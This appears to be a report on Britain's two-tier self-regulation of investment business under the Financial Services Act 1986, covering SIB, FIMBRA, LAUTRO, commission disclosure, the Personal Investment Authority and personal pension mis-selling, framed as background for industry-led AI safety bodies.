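# What the collapse of Britain's financial self-regulatory bodies suggests for industry-led AI safety bodies

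## How Britain handed financial regulation to industry bodies

Under self-regulation, an industry's own firms run or fund the body that writes and enforces their rules. Britain regulated most investment business this way from 1988, under a supervising board with statutory powers, and had abandoned the system by 2001. The episode is relevant now because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a broadly similar standards body for the most capable AI models.

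### The City before 1986

Private clubs ran the City of London, home to Britain's main financial markets, for most of its history. *Private regulation versus government regulation* (Booth, 2022) traces the Stock Exchange back to a club that 150 brokers and jobbers (dealers trading on their own account) formed in a coffee house in 1761. By 1812 the exchange had a written rule book covering settlement and default. Members gave up some profitable practices because they all gained from the exchange's good reputation, and the exchange could expel anyone who continued them. Booth, an economist who thinks well of private regulation, concedes that customers carried most of the risk. The principle was caveat emptor, "let the buyer beware", and people who bought a poor policy on bad advice had no automatic redress.

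The Bank of England stood above the clubs, and its authority over the City was largely informal. The Spectator's *Gower power* (1984) describes an earlier time when the Governor's raised eyebrows were enough to ruin a banker who behaved badly.

Parliament had added some limited licensing. *Regulators as Rule Makers* (Black, 1993), an Oxford thesis that draws on interviews with regulators, describes how it worked. Under the Prevention of Fraud (Investments) Act 1958, the Department of Trade licensed securities dealers more or less on request. It also exempted so many firms, over 400 by 1981, that exemption became a mark of status. The Act did not cover investment managers and advisers at all. By contrast, the department controlled the deeds of unit trusts, the pooled funds sold to small savers, so closely that approval could take months. A separate 1977 law required insurance brokers to register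 only if they used the word "broker", so a seller could avoid registering by calling himself an adviser.

The industry had tried to fill some of these gaps by agreement. The Bank of England set up a Council for the Securities Industry to coordinate self-regulation, but gave it no formal powers and no permanent staff. In 1979 the council decided against a code for investment managers because it had found "no evidence of abuse". In 1981 the two main associations of life insurers agreed a ceiling on the commissions that companies paid to intermediaries, so that intermediaries would not simply recommend whichever company paid them most. The ceiling bound only members, so companies that wanted to pay more resigned from the associations, and the agreement had collapsed by 1982. The insurers then asked the government for statutory controls, but it refused.

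### Gower's review

The immediate cause of reform was a run of failures among small investment firms. The largest was Norton Warburg, which collapsed in 1981. The Department of Trade had recently renewed the firm's licence, and the Bank of England had advised its former employees to invest their redundancy money with it. That year the government asked Jim Gower, a professor of company law, to review investor protection. He published a discussion document in 1982, and the first part of his final report reached the Commons on 18 January 1984 (Hansard, 1984).

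Gower found the existing rules irrational, with too much control over unit trusts and too little over advisers and managers. He wanted only to stop reasonable people from being made fools of. His scheme, as Black describes it, had a wide legal definition of "investment" and required everyone in the business to obtain authorisation. Associations of practitioners would handle daily regulation under a public authority. He left open whether that authority should be a government department or a free-standing commission, though he preferred a commission. The associations' rules would have to protect investors at least as well as the authority's own, and their governing bodies would need enough independence from what he called the "sectional interests" of members.

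He argued for using practitioners because he expected that junior officials left to regulate the City day by day would apply old precedents until nobody outside the office understood them. But he also warned that, without surveillance, self-regulation could decay into a set of cartels with rules that nobody reviewed or properly enforced.

The City disliked the plan. Merchant banks did not want to join an association that would lend their reputation to less respectable competitors, and the Stock Exchange would not accept any limit on its authority over its own members. Gower himself doubted that anything would come of the report. A separate dispute rescued it. The competition authorities had taken the Stock Exchange to court over its fixed commissions, and in July 1983 the government agreed to withdraw the exchange from the case if it reformed. Bellringer and Michie (2014), in *Big Bang in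 the City of London*, treat that agreement as the origin of the transformation of October 1986, known as the Big Bang. The reforms were going to end the old separation between brokers, who acted for clients, and jobbers, who traded for themselves. Banks bought up both, and a single group could now advise clients, manage their money and sell them its own shares. Police reports of rising fraud added to the pressure. By 1984 even people who had ignored Gower accepted that the City needed new rules, but they disagreed about who should write them.

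### Why ministers chose the industry

Norman Tebbit, the Secretary of State for Trade and Industry, defended self-regulation in a Commons debate in July 1984 (Hansard, 1984). He argued that practitioners knew the details of their own businesses, could enforce the spirit of a rule as well as its letter, could act quickly and would pay for themselves. Government regulation, he said, tended to ossify because Parliament rarely found time to update the law. He wanted lay members and customers on the new bodies to stop them turning into "closed shops or cosy clubs". Jonathan Aitken, one of his own backbenchers, thought recent self-regulation at the insurance market Lloyd's of London had been woefully inadequate.

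Six months later Tebbit presented a White Paper setting out the government's plans for legislation. Hansard (1985) records him praising "self-regulation within a statutory framework" and claiming that people in the City spotted the black sheep among them faster than any government could. John Smith, for Labour, replied that the scandals had come less from weak law than from a lack of will and machinery to enforce it. He wanted an independent commission and accused Tebbit of giving in to interested parties.

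Smith's charge was partly right, though the motives were mixed. Black's account gives weight to the Conservatives' dislike of new public agencies and to the Bank of England's belief that a practitioner-run system would help London win international business. It also shows how much the government needed the City's cooperation. City firms made clear that good staff would not come forward to work for a statutory regulator, and once ministers accepted this, the industry had considerable say over the terms. Gower called the White Paper's balance ingenious, and its presentation "so ingenious as to amount almost to a confidence trick", because the new central board would do most of what a public commission does while looking like a private company.

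### What the 1986 Act set up

Parliament passed the Financial Services Act in November 1986, and the system came into force on 29 April 1988. The Act prohibited anyone from carrying on investment business in the United Kingdom without authorisation or an exemption, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison. The scheme differed from a voluntary code because a firm could choose which regulator to join but had to have one.

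The Act gave the powers to make and enforce rules to the Secretary of State, who could pass most of them to a "designated agency". MPs had the Act name the agency as the Securities and Investments Board (SIB), a private company. SIB received its powers in May 1987. The Secretary of State and the Governor of the Bank of England jointly appointed its board, and it reported to the minister every year. By design, the minister had little day-to-day control. He could order SIB to change a rule because it harmed competition, but if the rules protected investors badly, he could only take back some or all of the powers. Black repeats a description of that sanction as a "nuclear deterrent", which is fair because it was too drastic for any ordinary disagreement.

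The self-regulating organisations (SROs) sat below SIB. Section 8 of the *Financial Services Act 1986* defined an SRO as a body that regulates investment business by enforcing binding rules on the firms that conduct it, where those firms are its members or otherwise under its control. A trade association that only issued advice would not have qualified.

An SRO needed SIB's formal recognition, and the conditions are in Schedule 2 of the *Financial Services Act 1986*. It had to:

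- admit only members who were "fit and proper" to do the business, and offer appeals against its decisions on admission, expulsion and discipline;
- have rules that protected investors, and be able to stop a member from resigning to escape an investigation;
- have adequate arrangements and resources to monitor its members and enforce compliance;
- investigate complaints, including complaints against itself;
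- share information with other regulators.

The people who made and enforced an organisation's rules also had to reflect a proper balance among its different members, and between the members' interests and the public's. To secure the second balance, they had to include enough people independent of the organisation, though the schedule did not specify how many. This requirement was not in the government's original design. Opposition members proposed it, lost in the Commons, and won in the House of Lords.

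SIB's powers over the SROs were uneven. It could refuse or withdraw recognition, and at first it could amend an SRO's rules without consent. It could not investigate an SRO's member unless the SRO asked it to, or seemed unable or unwilling to do the job. It could not merge SROs or redraw their boundaries. If an applicant met the conditions, SIB had to recognise it unless another SRO already covered the same business. Ministers included this exception so that regulators would not compete for members by lowering their standards.

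The industry funded both levels of regulation, with no public funds. Members' fees supported the SROs. SIB started with an advance from the Bank of England, which had reached nearly £9 million by 1988, and was then funded by charges to the recognised bodies and to the firms it regulated itself. The people who approved an SRO's budget were largely the people it inspected.

Firms that did not want to join an SRO could apply to SIB directly. The government provided this route mainly for constitutional reasons, because otherwise a private body would have decided who could work in the industry. Few firms used it, and most were banks and building societies. Black records that they stayed out of the life insurance SRO partly because life insurers dominated it.

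The most contested protection was for the regulators. Section 187 of the *Financial Services Act 1986* shielded an SRO and its staff from damages for anything they did or failed to do as regulators, unless they had acted in bad faith. Michael Howard, the minister in charge of the bill, first opposed this immunity but changed his mind in June 1986. Hansard (1986) records two reasons. The threat of a lawsuit might stop an SRO from acting when, as would sometimes happen, it had to move fast on incomplete evidence against firms far richer than itself. Able people might also refuse to serve if they risked personal liability.

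Nicholas Budgen, a Conservative, objected that a judge would make allowance for urgency, and that the Stock Exchange had no immunity and had never lost such a case. Howard granted both points but answered that the fear of litigation was enough to do the damage. Paddy Ashdown, a Liberal, said the minister had heard the same arguments in committee and moved only under pressure from the City. Bryan Gould of Labour proposed a narrower immunity that would have stopped regulated firms from suing but still allowed investors to sue. This would have at least partly met Howard's first concern, but the government rejected it. Investors could still sue the firm that broke the rules, claim on a compensation scheme, or ask a court to make the SRO obey the law, as ministers had explained in a written answer that May, in Hansard (1986), but they could not recover damages from a regulator for carelessness.

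### The five bodies

Seven would-be SROs had come forward by January 1986, and mergers reduced them to five. Social divisions shaped the boundaries between them as much as logic did. The merchant banks that founded the fund managers' body did not want to share a body with small advisers, and neither did the life insurers. The recognition dates below come from a parliamentary answer in Hansard (1988), and the membership figures come from later answers in Hansard (1991) and, for the 1992 figures, Hansard.

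| Body | What it covered | Recognition by SIB | Members, May 1991 | Members, 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Intermediaries, Managers and Brokers Regulatory Association (FIMBRA) | Independent financial advisers; small managers and brokers | 14 December 1987 | 7,126 | No figure given |
| Association of Futures Brokers and Dealers (AFBD) | Futures brokers and dealers | 13 January 1988 | 10 (after merger) | – |
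| Investment Management Regulatory Organisation (IMRO) | Fund managers, including managers of pension funds | 27 January 1988 | 1,249 | 1,248 |
| The Securities Association (TSA) | Stockbrokers and securities dealers | Pending on 29 January 1988 | – (merged) | – |
| Life Assurance and Unit Trust Regulatory Organisation (LAUTRO) | Marketing of life insurance and unit trusts by the companies that produced them | Pending on 29 January 1988 | 663 | 640 |
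| *Securities and Futures Authority (SFA), formed in 1991 from AFBD and TSA* | *Securities and futures firms* | – | 1,391 | 1,342 |

FIMBRA, whose members were mostly small businesses, had about two thirds of all SRO memberships in 1991. SIB regulated 76 firms directly. Professional bodies, mainly those for solicitors and accountants, authorised a further 17,762 firms that did investment work as a sideline.

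Because the Act divided regulation by activity, one company could answer to several bodies. If a life insurer sold pensions through its own sales force and invested the premiums itself, LAUTRO regulated the selling, IMRO regulated the investing, and the Department of Trade and Industry monitored the insurer's solvency under separate insurance law. If independent advisers also sold the same pension, FIMBRA regulated their advice. The Governor of the Bank of England had anticipated this difficulty in a January 1986 speech, published in the Bank's *City regulation after Big Bang*. He said that each supervisor would remain responsible for his own area but must consider the rest of the firm, and that the procedures for sharing information still had to be agreed.

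### Between the club and the state

This report distinguishes three ways of regulating an industry. In pure self-regulation, firms write and enforce their own rules, and no public authority approves the rules or can step in. The Council for the Securities Industry was close to this. In direct state regulation, a public authority does the work itself, as the Department of Trade did with unit trusts. In supervised self-regulation, an industry body does the daily work under a statutory backstop, meaning a public authority with legal power to approve, overrule or replace it.

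Britain's two-tier system was supervised self-regulation in which, unusually, the supervisor was itself a private company. The Governor's speech compared it with the United States, where the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) also sits above self-regulatory organisations. However, the SEC is a statutory body with public money and a budget that Congress must approve, and the President appoints its members with the Senate's consent. SIB had comparable functions but much weaker ties to the legislature. Observers have therefore disagreed about whether the system expanded or reduced the state's role. Booth saw the 1986 Act as the start of state control over who could do investment business and how, while Smith saw a retreat from public responsibility. Booth is right that the legal powers were new and compulsory, but Smith had noticed that private bodies would be using them.

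Such an arrangement can go wrong through capture, fragmentation or loss of legitimacy. *Capture* occurs when a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without corruption, because a regulator that depends on an industry for money, staff and information may come to see problems as the industry does. *Fragmentation* occurs when responsibility is split among several regulators, so that some conduct falls under two sets of rules and some under none. A body has *legitimacy* when firms, customers and Parliament accept its right to make rules and punish those who break them. Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. An industry body that tries to prove it is not captured may write rules so strict that its own members stop accepting them, and something like this happened to SIB almost at once.

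### From "equivalent" to "adequate"

Following Gower, the original Act required each SRO's rules to give investors protection *equivalent* to SIB's own. SIB took this to mean equivalent in each respect, though it could have meant roughly as good overall. That tied every SRO's rule book to SIB's, which was very long. Black finds several causes for its length. Lawyers at the Department of Trade and Industry would not hand over powers until they had seen the detail. City firms feared lawsuits under section 62, which let anyone who lost money through a breach of the rules sue the firm responsible, so they asked for precise wording and exemptions. SIB also had to show sceptics in Parliament that it would be tough. In March and April 1988 alone, it issued more than fifty amendments.

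The SROs complained that they had no room to write rules for their own markets, which was supposed to be the reason for having SROs. Firms that belonged to two SROs complained that the rule books differed, for instance on advertising. In February 1988 it emerged that Sir Kenneth Berrill, SIB's chairman, would not get a second term, although he had said publicly that he wanted to stay. The Bank of England and the Trade Secretary, Lord Young, had decided this months before. Berrill's successor, David Walker, was an executive director of the Bank. Commentators at the time saw the change as the City's victory over its regulator, and whatever the faults of the rule book, it is hard to see it as evidence of SIB's independence.

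Walker's reforms went into the Companies Act 1989. An SRO's rules, together with the SIB rules that applied to its members, now had to provide *adequate* protection. To judge this, SIB had to consider the type of business, the kinds of investor involved, and how effectively the SRO enforced compliance. SIB cut its own rulebook to ten general principles and forty core rules, and left a third tier of detailed rules to the SROs. Regulators had to consider what their rules cost firms to follow. Only private investors kept the right to sue under section 62.

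The industry got only part of what it wanted. SIB lost its power to rewrite an SRO's rules, but its principles and core rules bound the SROs' members directly for the first time. Black concludes that the new test changed attitudes more than substance, and the change in attitudes did not last. In an October 1989 working paper, SIB complained that the SROs behaved more like trade associations than regulators, and proposed to put itself at the centre of policy. The AFBD replied that SIB resolved every argument in favour of "a large and dominant SIB".

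The adequacy test required SIB to judge, among other things, the quality of each SRO's enforcement. Until the Maxwell affair forced a rethink, SIB's main evidence for this was a series of self-assessments submitted by the SROs.

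## FIMBRA and LAUTRO: the regulators of financial advisers and life insurers

Two of the five SROs dealt mainly with ordinary savers. FIMBRA regulated independent financial advisers, and LAUTRO regulated how life insurers and unit trust companies sold their own products. These savers could not easily protect themselves. As Black explains, people often bought life insurance as a long-term savings plan, and a buyer might wait ten or twenty years to learn what it was worth and even then not know whether another company would have done better. In a survey by the Office of Fair Trading, the government's competition and consumer authority, 89 per cent of people said they were confident about handling their finances, although most had little interest in insurance and did not shop around for it. Because buyers could not judge quality, companies competed for sellers instead, by paying them commission.

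### FIMBRA's money problem

FIMBRA was formed in April 1986, when an association of small investment firms merged with one of insurance brokers. Most of its roughly 7,000 members were small, and some were one-person businesses on the high street. Inspecting a two-person office takes time however little the office earns, so regulation was expensive relative to what members could pay. Hansard (1994) gives the fees for a typical firm with two registered advisers and a gross income of £75,000. FIMBRA charged it £1,260 for 1994–95, while IMRO would have charged £2,633 and SIB £3,025 on the previous year's scales.

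By early 1991 the Labour MP Mo Mowlam was telling the press that FIMBRA might go bankrupt. The minister, John Redwood, replied that FIMBRA had net cash in the bank and a plan to cover the next year's costs (Hansard, 1991). In December 1992 it had a deficit of £343,000, which its chairman, Sir Gordon Downey, expected to reduce or clear within the year (Durman, 1992, *Financial advisers support product levy*). That deficit was manageable, but the compensation bills were far larger.

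The Investors Compensation Scheme paid private investors when an authorised firm could not meet their claims. It covered theft and unfinished transactions, but paid for negligent advice only if its managers thought this essential to fairness. An investor could recover all of the first £30,000 lost and 90 per cent of the next £20,000, or £48,000 at most. The scheme levied the failed firm's SRO, which collected the money from its remaining members. Each SRO's liability was capped based on its members' combined income from regulated business. The other SROs contributed beyond that cap, on the theory that every firm gains when investors feel safe.

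FIMBRA's members had the lowest combined income of any SRO's members and accounted for most of the claims. According to Black, the scheme's total cost for 1991–92 was £37 million, of which £32 million was due to the failure of FIMBRA firms. For 1992–93 the total was £17 million, of which £15.6 million was due to FIMBRA firms.

The Independent's *Investor protection scheme pays 12m pounds* (1992) reports that the scheme paid £4.1 million in 1991–92 to clients of Dunsdale Securities, a failed FIMBRA member. Divided equally among the 7,126 members FIMBRA had in May 1991, that would have been about £575 each, though an equal split is only an illustration because firms differed in size. The failure of another member, Robert Carter & Partners, cost a further £2.1 million. Together the two failures cost more than £5 million, the point above which LAUTRO's members had agreed to pay FIMBRA's share,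 up to £19 million. If FIMBRA's members had paid the whole £32 million themselves, the average would have been about £4,500, more than three times the annual fee that the typical two-person firm later paid. Insurance limited the industry's total levy to £25 million that year, but the scheme could not renew the policy at an acceptable price.

The life insurers had a commercial reason to help. Independent advisers made 40 per cent of life insurance sales (Dobie, 1992, *The people's friend is drowning*), and the insurers wanted to keep them in business. Their help kept FIMBRA going, but it had two drawbacks. The first was that the insurers paid compensation above £5 million while FIMBRA monitored the firms. Economists worry that compensation makes investors careless and firms reckless, and Black points out that this danger is smaller if whoever pays the compensation also does the monitoring.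 The second was that FIMBRA came to rely on the companies whose products its members were supposed to judge impartially.

The costs drove some advisers out of the independent sector. The Consumers' Association surveyed 209 independent advisers in 1989 and found that the expense of regulation was the main reason for giving up independence and becoming an agent of one insurer. Each adviser who did so left fewer firms to share FIMBRA's costs.

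Meanwhile, many victims were still waiting for money. In the late 1980s some FIMBRA members had persuaded elderly people to mortgage their homes and invest the proceeds. These "home income plans" worked only if house and share prices kept rising, and regulators banned further sales in about 1990. In a July 1992 debate (Hansard, 1992), Labour's Paul Boateng complained that seven bodies were handling the complaints and none was in overall control. Victims could not claim on the compensation scheme until FIMBRA had suspended the adviser, and the £48,000 limit was often less than the loss. Boateng was attacking the government, but Black also describes disputes over who should pay, because different rules covered the mortgage and the investment. That October, 44 MPs signed a motion, *Victims Of Fisher Prew-Smith Ltd* (UK Parliament, 1992), that called the collapse of one such FIMBRA firm further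 evidence that self-regulation had failed.

### Polarisation

Before 1986 some sellers of life insurance gave the impression that they were independent brokers when they were tied to two or three insurers. An insurer might have lent the seller money interest-free, bought part of the business, or promised a higher rate of commission in return for more sales. SIB responded with a rule called *polarisation*, which required an adviser on life insurance or unit trusts to be either a tied agent, selling one company's products, or fully independent, choosing from the whole market. An independent adviser had to recommend the generally available product that best met the customer's needs, while a tied agent had to recommend the best in the company's own range. SIB at first required only tied agents to tell customers their status, because it assumed that independents would advertise theirs. When it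 found that neither group was telling customers, it extended the requirement to independents.

SIB had not foreseen that the five main high-street banks and nine of the ten largest building societies (mutually owned mortgage lenders) would each tie themselves to a single insurer. Polarisation made sellers more honest about their status, but it narrowed the choice that many customers saw, because most people went to a bank or building society first for advice. In 1991 SIB considered letting agents represent several companies but decided against it, because customers might again lose track of whom the seller worked for and it was unclear which company would answer for the agent's mistakes.

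A bank with a tied sales force could also own an independent advice firm and send customers there. LAUTRO's first rules restricted these referrals much more tightly than SIB's did. The Director General of Fair Trading objected that bank customers would be left "bereft of advice", and the Secretary of State made LAUTRO relax them. LAUTRO could argue that strict separation kept the adviser's status clear. But life insurers dominated LAUTRO and competed with the banks, so the restriction also resembled the cartel behaviour that Gower had warned about.

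### The dispute over commission

LAUTRO existed mainly to control commission. Life insurers were already authorised under the Act and did not need an SRO to trade, but they wanted a new ceiling on payments to independent advisers to replace the voluntary one that had collapsed in 1982. The Act specifically barred SIB from setting a ceiling. Ministers regarded a statutory ceiling as price fixing but were willing to let an SRO run a commission agreement.

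Companies that joined LAUTRO's Maximum Commissions Agreement limited the commission they paid to independent advisers. In return, their buyers were told only that the commission was within LAUTRO's limits ("soft disclosure"). Buyers from companies outside the agreement had to be told the actual amount before the sale ("hard disclosure"). The agreement therefore rewarded companies for joining by letting them keep the amount secret. It also did not limit payments to tied agents.

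Supporters thought the ceiling would stop advisers from recommending whichever company paid most. Critics considered it a cartel of established insurers, because a new company could not offer higher commission to break into the market. In March 1988 the Director General sided with the critics, and Lord Young, the Trade Secretary, said that LAUTRO should not be recognised until it had set a date for ending the agreement. LAUTRO chose 1 January 1990. Before that date, by some reports, tied agents were earning up to 70 per cent more than the agreement allowed independents, and many firms gave up their independence.

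The ceiling had probably held commissions down. By 1993 average commission on endowment policies, which combine savings with life cover, was 124 per cent of LAUTRO's old level for independents and 144 per cent for tied agents. Competition had not reduced the cost of selling life insurance, perhaps because buyers still did not see the price.

From 1990 the insurer sent the buyer details of the independent adviser's commission after the sale, as a percentage of the premium. The Director General rejected this in April 1990. SIB defended soft disclosure again in its review of retail rules, and the Office of Fair Trading rejected that too in March 1993. SIB's best argument was that it would be unfair to make independents reveal their commission if tied agents did not have to, because customers might think that a tied agent's advice was free. The Director General replied that independents could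 draw attention to the tied agents' secrecy, which SIB called naive. Both sides commissioned research on whether disclosure would destroy the independent sector, but neither study settled the question. In the Consumers' Association's survey, only 4 per cent of independent advisers said they would definitely become tied if they had to disclose commission at the point of sale. The survey was small and relied on advisers' predictions of their own behaviour, but it gives little support to SIB's fear.

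SIB also argued that commission was "interesting and important rather than vital" and that buyers would give it too much weight. The Director General said that this had never been a respectable argument, since an adviser should be able to put the figure in context. He seems right, because the industry itself defended commission by saying that nobody buys life insurance unless a salesman persuades them to, and that is a reason to tell buyers what the salesman earns.

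A parallel dispute over insurers' charges shows that disclosure could be technically correct without informing buyers. The insurers and their actuaries wanted to express charges as a "reduction in yield", the number of percentage points that charges took off the annual return. SIB at first doubted that buyers would understand this but gave way. In a 1990 Gallup survey, 65 per cent of consumers thought a 2 per cent reduction in yield sounded somewhere between reasonable and very low. On a 25-year pension plan with a premium of £1,000 a year, a reduction of that size would remove more than £26 of every £100 otherwise payable. Consumer groups lacked the technical knowledge to argue with the actuaries, so most of the detailed advice SIB received came from the industry. SIB later added a cash figure to help buyers understand the percentage.

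In July 1993 the Chancellor, whose department had taken over financial regulation the year before, ordered SIB to require hard disclosure by independent advisers. He also wanted tied agents to reveal what they earned, which both SIB and the Office of Fair Trading had opposed. More than five years after the system began, buyers were still not shown an independent adviser's commission in cash before they signed, and SIB changed its rules only after this order. Black finds that SIB became better at resisting the insurers over these years, but that the competition authority and ministers pushed for the repeated changes. Since ministers could order changes only on competition grounds, buyers got the information largely because secrecy about commission also happened to be a competition problem.

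By January 1994, LAUTRO had fined sixteen life insurers, mostly for failing to prevent misconduct by their sales staff (Durman, 1994, *Troubles multiply for life industry watchdog*). One of them, Life Association of Scotland, had ignored its own compliance staff's concerns. The fines are evidence that the insurers had not simply captured their regulator, but they also show how widespread the misconduct was.

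### The Clucas review and the Personal Investment Authority

SIB asked Sir Kenneth Clucas, a member of FIMBRA's council, to review retail regulation. He reported in March 1992 and proposed a single SRO, the Personal Investment Authority (PIA), for all firms that dealt with private investors. The PIA would end the overlap between FIMBRA and LAUTRO and spread the compensation levy over more and richer firms. Durman thought the review was driven more by money than by any demand for better investor protection.

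FIMBRA's members preferred a different solution, a small levy on every product sold, so that policyholders would pay for their own protection. They applauded a call for one at their annual meeting in December 1992. Clucas told them that he had at first strongly preferred such a levy but had given it up as impractical. Downey said it needed help from the government and the insurers, and that neither was offering any.

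The insurers would support the PIA only if every firm that sold life insurance or unit trusts to the public joined, including the banks. Otherwise, the insurers might stop paying for failed advisers. The banks held back, partly because they did not want to share a regulator with tiny advice firms. The Chancellor, Norman Lamont, would not back the plan in public. The Independent's *Lamont declines to back regulator* reports that some regulators suspected the Treasury did not want to be associated with a body that might fail.

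The composition of the board caused as much trouble as the funding. Clucas had wanted practitioners to hold two thirds of the seats, with enough public-interest members that they could side with either the product companies or the advisers to outvote the other. Andrew Large, who became SIB's chairman in 1992, then called for much higher standards, and the plan changed. The Independent's *PIA set for recognition this week* describes the resulting board of 21, which had equal numbers of industry and public-interest directors plus the chief executive.

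Few people liked the make-up of the PIA's board. Standard Life's representative resigned early in 1994 because he thought it had too many outsiders. BAT Industries, which owned two large insurers, wanted only public-interest directors and the chief executive on the board, with the industry confined to a committee. The Consumers' Association said that the public-interest directors named so far hardly represented small savers (Kay, 1994, *New investment watchdog under fire from all sides*). Independent advisers lost a seat in the final reshuffle and also faced higher costs, because the PIA proposed to raise total fees by 18 per cent.

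### Prudential's refusal, and the freedom to choose a regulator

In March 1994 Prudential, a leading life insurer, rejected the PIA and applied for direct regulation by SIB, the closest thing to a statutory regulator that the Act offered. Its chief executive, Mick Newmarch, did not believe that the PIA could protect savers adequately at a reasonable cost (Durman (1994), in *Prudential rejects regulation by PIA*). He had already argued that delegating statutory powers to a private body was an untested idea that had failed, and that Britain should return to ordinary statutory regulation.

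Other large firms hesitated. Allied Dunbar, Standard Life and the Halifax Building Society had still not decided on 12 July whether to join the PIA, according to *Refuseniks hold out against joining PIA* (Coyle, 1994). About 3,000 small advisers had not signed up by mid-June, and many feared that the banks would control the new body.

The PIA was vulnerable to all this because SIB could not order a firm to join a particular SRO. The government had included direct regulation by SIB as a constitutional safeguard, but it also let firms refuse a regulator they disliked. The threat to do so was most useful to the firms whose money the PIA needed. This option was of little use to most small firms, because a two-person adviser would have paid more than twice as much under SIB as under FIMBRA. Insurance brokers were an exception. Many could use their own professional body instead of FIMBRA, because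 SIB had agreed in 1991 to raise the limit on investments from 25 to 49 per cent of their business. Clucas wanted this route closed once the new SRO existed.

A self-regulatory body that needs its members' consent has to negotiate with them, and the PIA spent two years negotiating over seats and levies. John Morgan, the chief executive of IMRO, objected to this, telling Dobie that there should not "be any negotiations when you are setting up a self-regulatory organisation". Firms do not seem to have simply chosen the weakest regulator, since Prudential moved up to the senior one. The PIA's authority suffered because it had to recruit the firms it was supposed to discipline.

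SIB ended the stalemate by closing off alternatives to the PIA. On 22 June 1994 it announced that it would recognise the PIA and gave notice that it was withdrawing recognition from FIMBRA and LAUTRO (Hansard, 1994). The PIA was to start work on 18 July. Early in July IMRO said that it would no longer supervise big sellers of retail products, and Lloyds Bank applied to the PIA, making clear that it felt it had no choice. Allied Dunbar had said earlier in the year that companies could not be coerced into joining, which was strictly true, but most firms had few other options.

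Firms still disagreed after the merger about who should pay for failed advisers. In 1995 the insurer Sun Life went to court over its share of a levy of about £16 million, arguing that PIA members should not have to pay for firms that had failed without ever joining the PIA. The compensation scheme had declared 53 firms in default in the year to April, and 49 of them had never been members (Cicutti (1995), in *Fraud protection under threat*). Other insurers seemed ready to withhold payment until the court ruled. In July the scheme was within hours of halting its offers to victims when the Treasury agreed to underwrite up to £17 million (Cicutti (1995), in *Treasury to support compensation scheme*). Ministers had chosen self-regulation partly because the industry would pay for it, but they were now guaranteeing its compensation scheme with public money. The High Court dismissed Sun Life's challenge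 at the end of August. Ceefax's *Insurers must compensate* (1995) reported that many of the claims behind the levy came from people whose advisers had told them to move their pensions into private plans.

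## The mis-selling of personal pensions

The claims that Sun Life did not want to help pay for came from the largest scandal of the two-tier system, the mis-selling of personal pensions. Mis-selling means selling a product on advice that is misleading or unsuitable for the buyer. Between 1988 and 1994, members of FIMBRA, LAUTRO and IMRO, and some firms that SIB supervised directly, sold personal pensions to more than a million people who would have done better in their employer's scheme. Putting this right took eight years and cost £11.8 billion.

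### The 1988 reforms

Until 1988 an employer could make joining its pension scheme a condition of the job. The Conservative government ended that, and from 1 July 1988 employees could leave their employer's scheme, or decline to join it, and buy a personal pension from an insurer, bank or building society. People who changed jobs could move the value of their old pension into a personal plan. Employees could also leave the State Earnings Related Pension Scheme (SERPS), a state pension that paid more to people who had earned more. If they did, the government paid part of their national insurance contributions, plus a bonus, into their personal plan.

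Slattery (2008), in *The Impact of Regulation on the UK Retail Pensions Market*, traces several motives for the personal pensions policy. Ministers worried about the future cost of SERPS. They wanted workers to change jobs more easily at a time of high unemployment, but employers' schemes treated early leavers badly. Ministers also preferred private ownership to saving through large institutions. Norman Fowler, the Secretary of State for Social Services, presented the policy as giving people more choice in how they saved for old age.

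The government advertised the change heavily, showing people freeing themselves from handcuffs, chains and straitjackets. In a Lords debate in November 1994, recorded in Hansard's *Pension transfer schemes*, the Labour peer Lord Haskel put the cost of the campaign at £1.2 million. By his figures, savers received £10 billion in national insurance rebates and £4 billion through the 2 per cent bonus.

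The National Association of Pension Funds, which represented employers' schemes, had an obvious interest in opposing the reform. The trade unions, the Consumers' Association and the Institute of Actuaries also opposed it, as did the Building Societies Association, even though its members stood to gain new business. Critics predicted that salespeople on commission would talk employees out of good schemes. They also calculated that leaving SERPS would benefit only women under 30 and men under about 37, even on the most optimistic forecasts of investment returns. The government refused to control what the new plans could charge.

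The government answered its critics by pointing to the new system of investor protection. In the Commons on 8 March 1988, an MP asked what the government would tell members of employers' schemes (quoted in Griggs, 2009, *The Switch to Private Pension Plans for Teachers, 1982-2002*). Michael Portillo, a junior minister, replied that it was not for the government to give personal advice. He said the Financial Services Act required sellers to give "best advice", which would include finding out whether a customer had an employer's pension and explaining what they might lose. Ministers were therefore relying on the SROs' rules as the main safeguard seven weeks before those rules came into force.

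### What an employee stood to lose

Most of the pensions people gave up were final-salary pensions, in which the employer promised an income for life based on the employee's salary near retirement and years of service, commonly one sixtieth of salary for each year. If the scheme's investments did badly, the employer had to make up the difference. With a personal pension, the saver built up a fund, bore the investment risk, and at retirement used the fund to buy an income for life (an annuity) at whatever rate the market offered. Employers rarely contributed to personal pensions.

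*Mis-selling of personal pension plans* (Ryley and Virgo, 1999) sets out three ways the losses arose. In an *opt-out*, an employee left the employer's scheme while staying in the job. A *non-joiner* was entitled to join the scheme but took a personal pension instead. In a *transfer*, someone moved benefits already built up in a scheme into a personal pension, usually after leaving the employer.

An invented example shows the sums at stake in opting out. A woman of 35 earns £12,000 a year, and her salary rises with prices until she retires at 60. Her employer's scheme pays a yearly pension of one sixtieth of salary for each year of service. She contributes 6 per cent of her salary and her employer 8.5 per cent, the rates Griggs gives for teachers. If she opts out, her own 6 per cent goes into a personal pension that grows by 3 per cent a year above inflation. Ryley and Virgo report that commission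 and charges often took up to a third or even a half of contributions in the first few years. The example assumes that they take half for two years, all of which goes to the seller, and that an annuity costs £20 for each £1 of yearly income.

| Illustration, in 1988 prices | Stays in the employer's scheme | Opts out |
|---|---|---|
| She pays each year | £720 | £720 |
| Her employer pays each year | £1,020 | Nothing |
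| The seller earns | Nothing | £720 over two years |
| Her fund at 60 | None needed | About £24,800 |
| Her yearly pension from 60, for those 25 years | £5,000 | About £1,240 |

She loses about three quarters of her pension. At the same annuity price, buying back the missing £3,760 a year would cost her about £75,000, and the seller made £720. About half of the gap comes from losing the employer's contributions and the rest from losing its guarantee, under which the employer had to pay the £5,000 however its investments performed. To match the scheme, her personal plan would have had to beat inflation by about 13 per cent a year for 25 years. The example leaves out the national insurance rebate, which would narrow the gap, and benefits for widowers, ill health and death in service, which would widen it.

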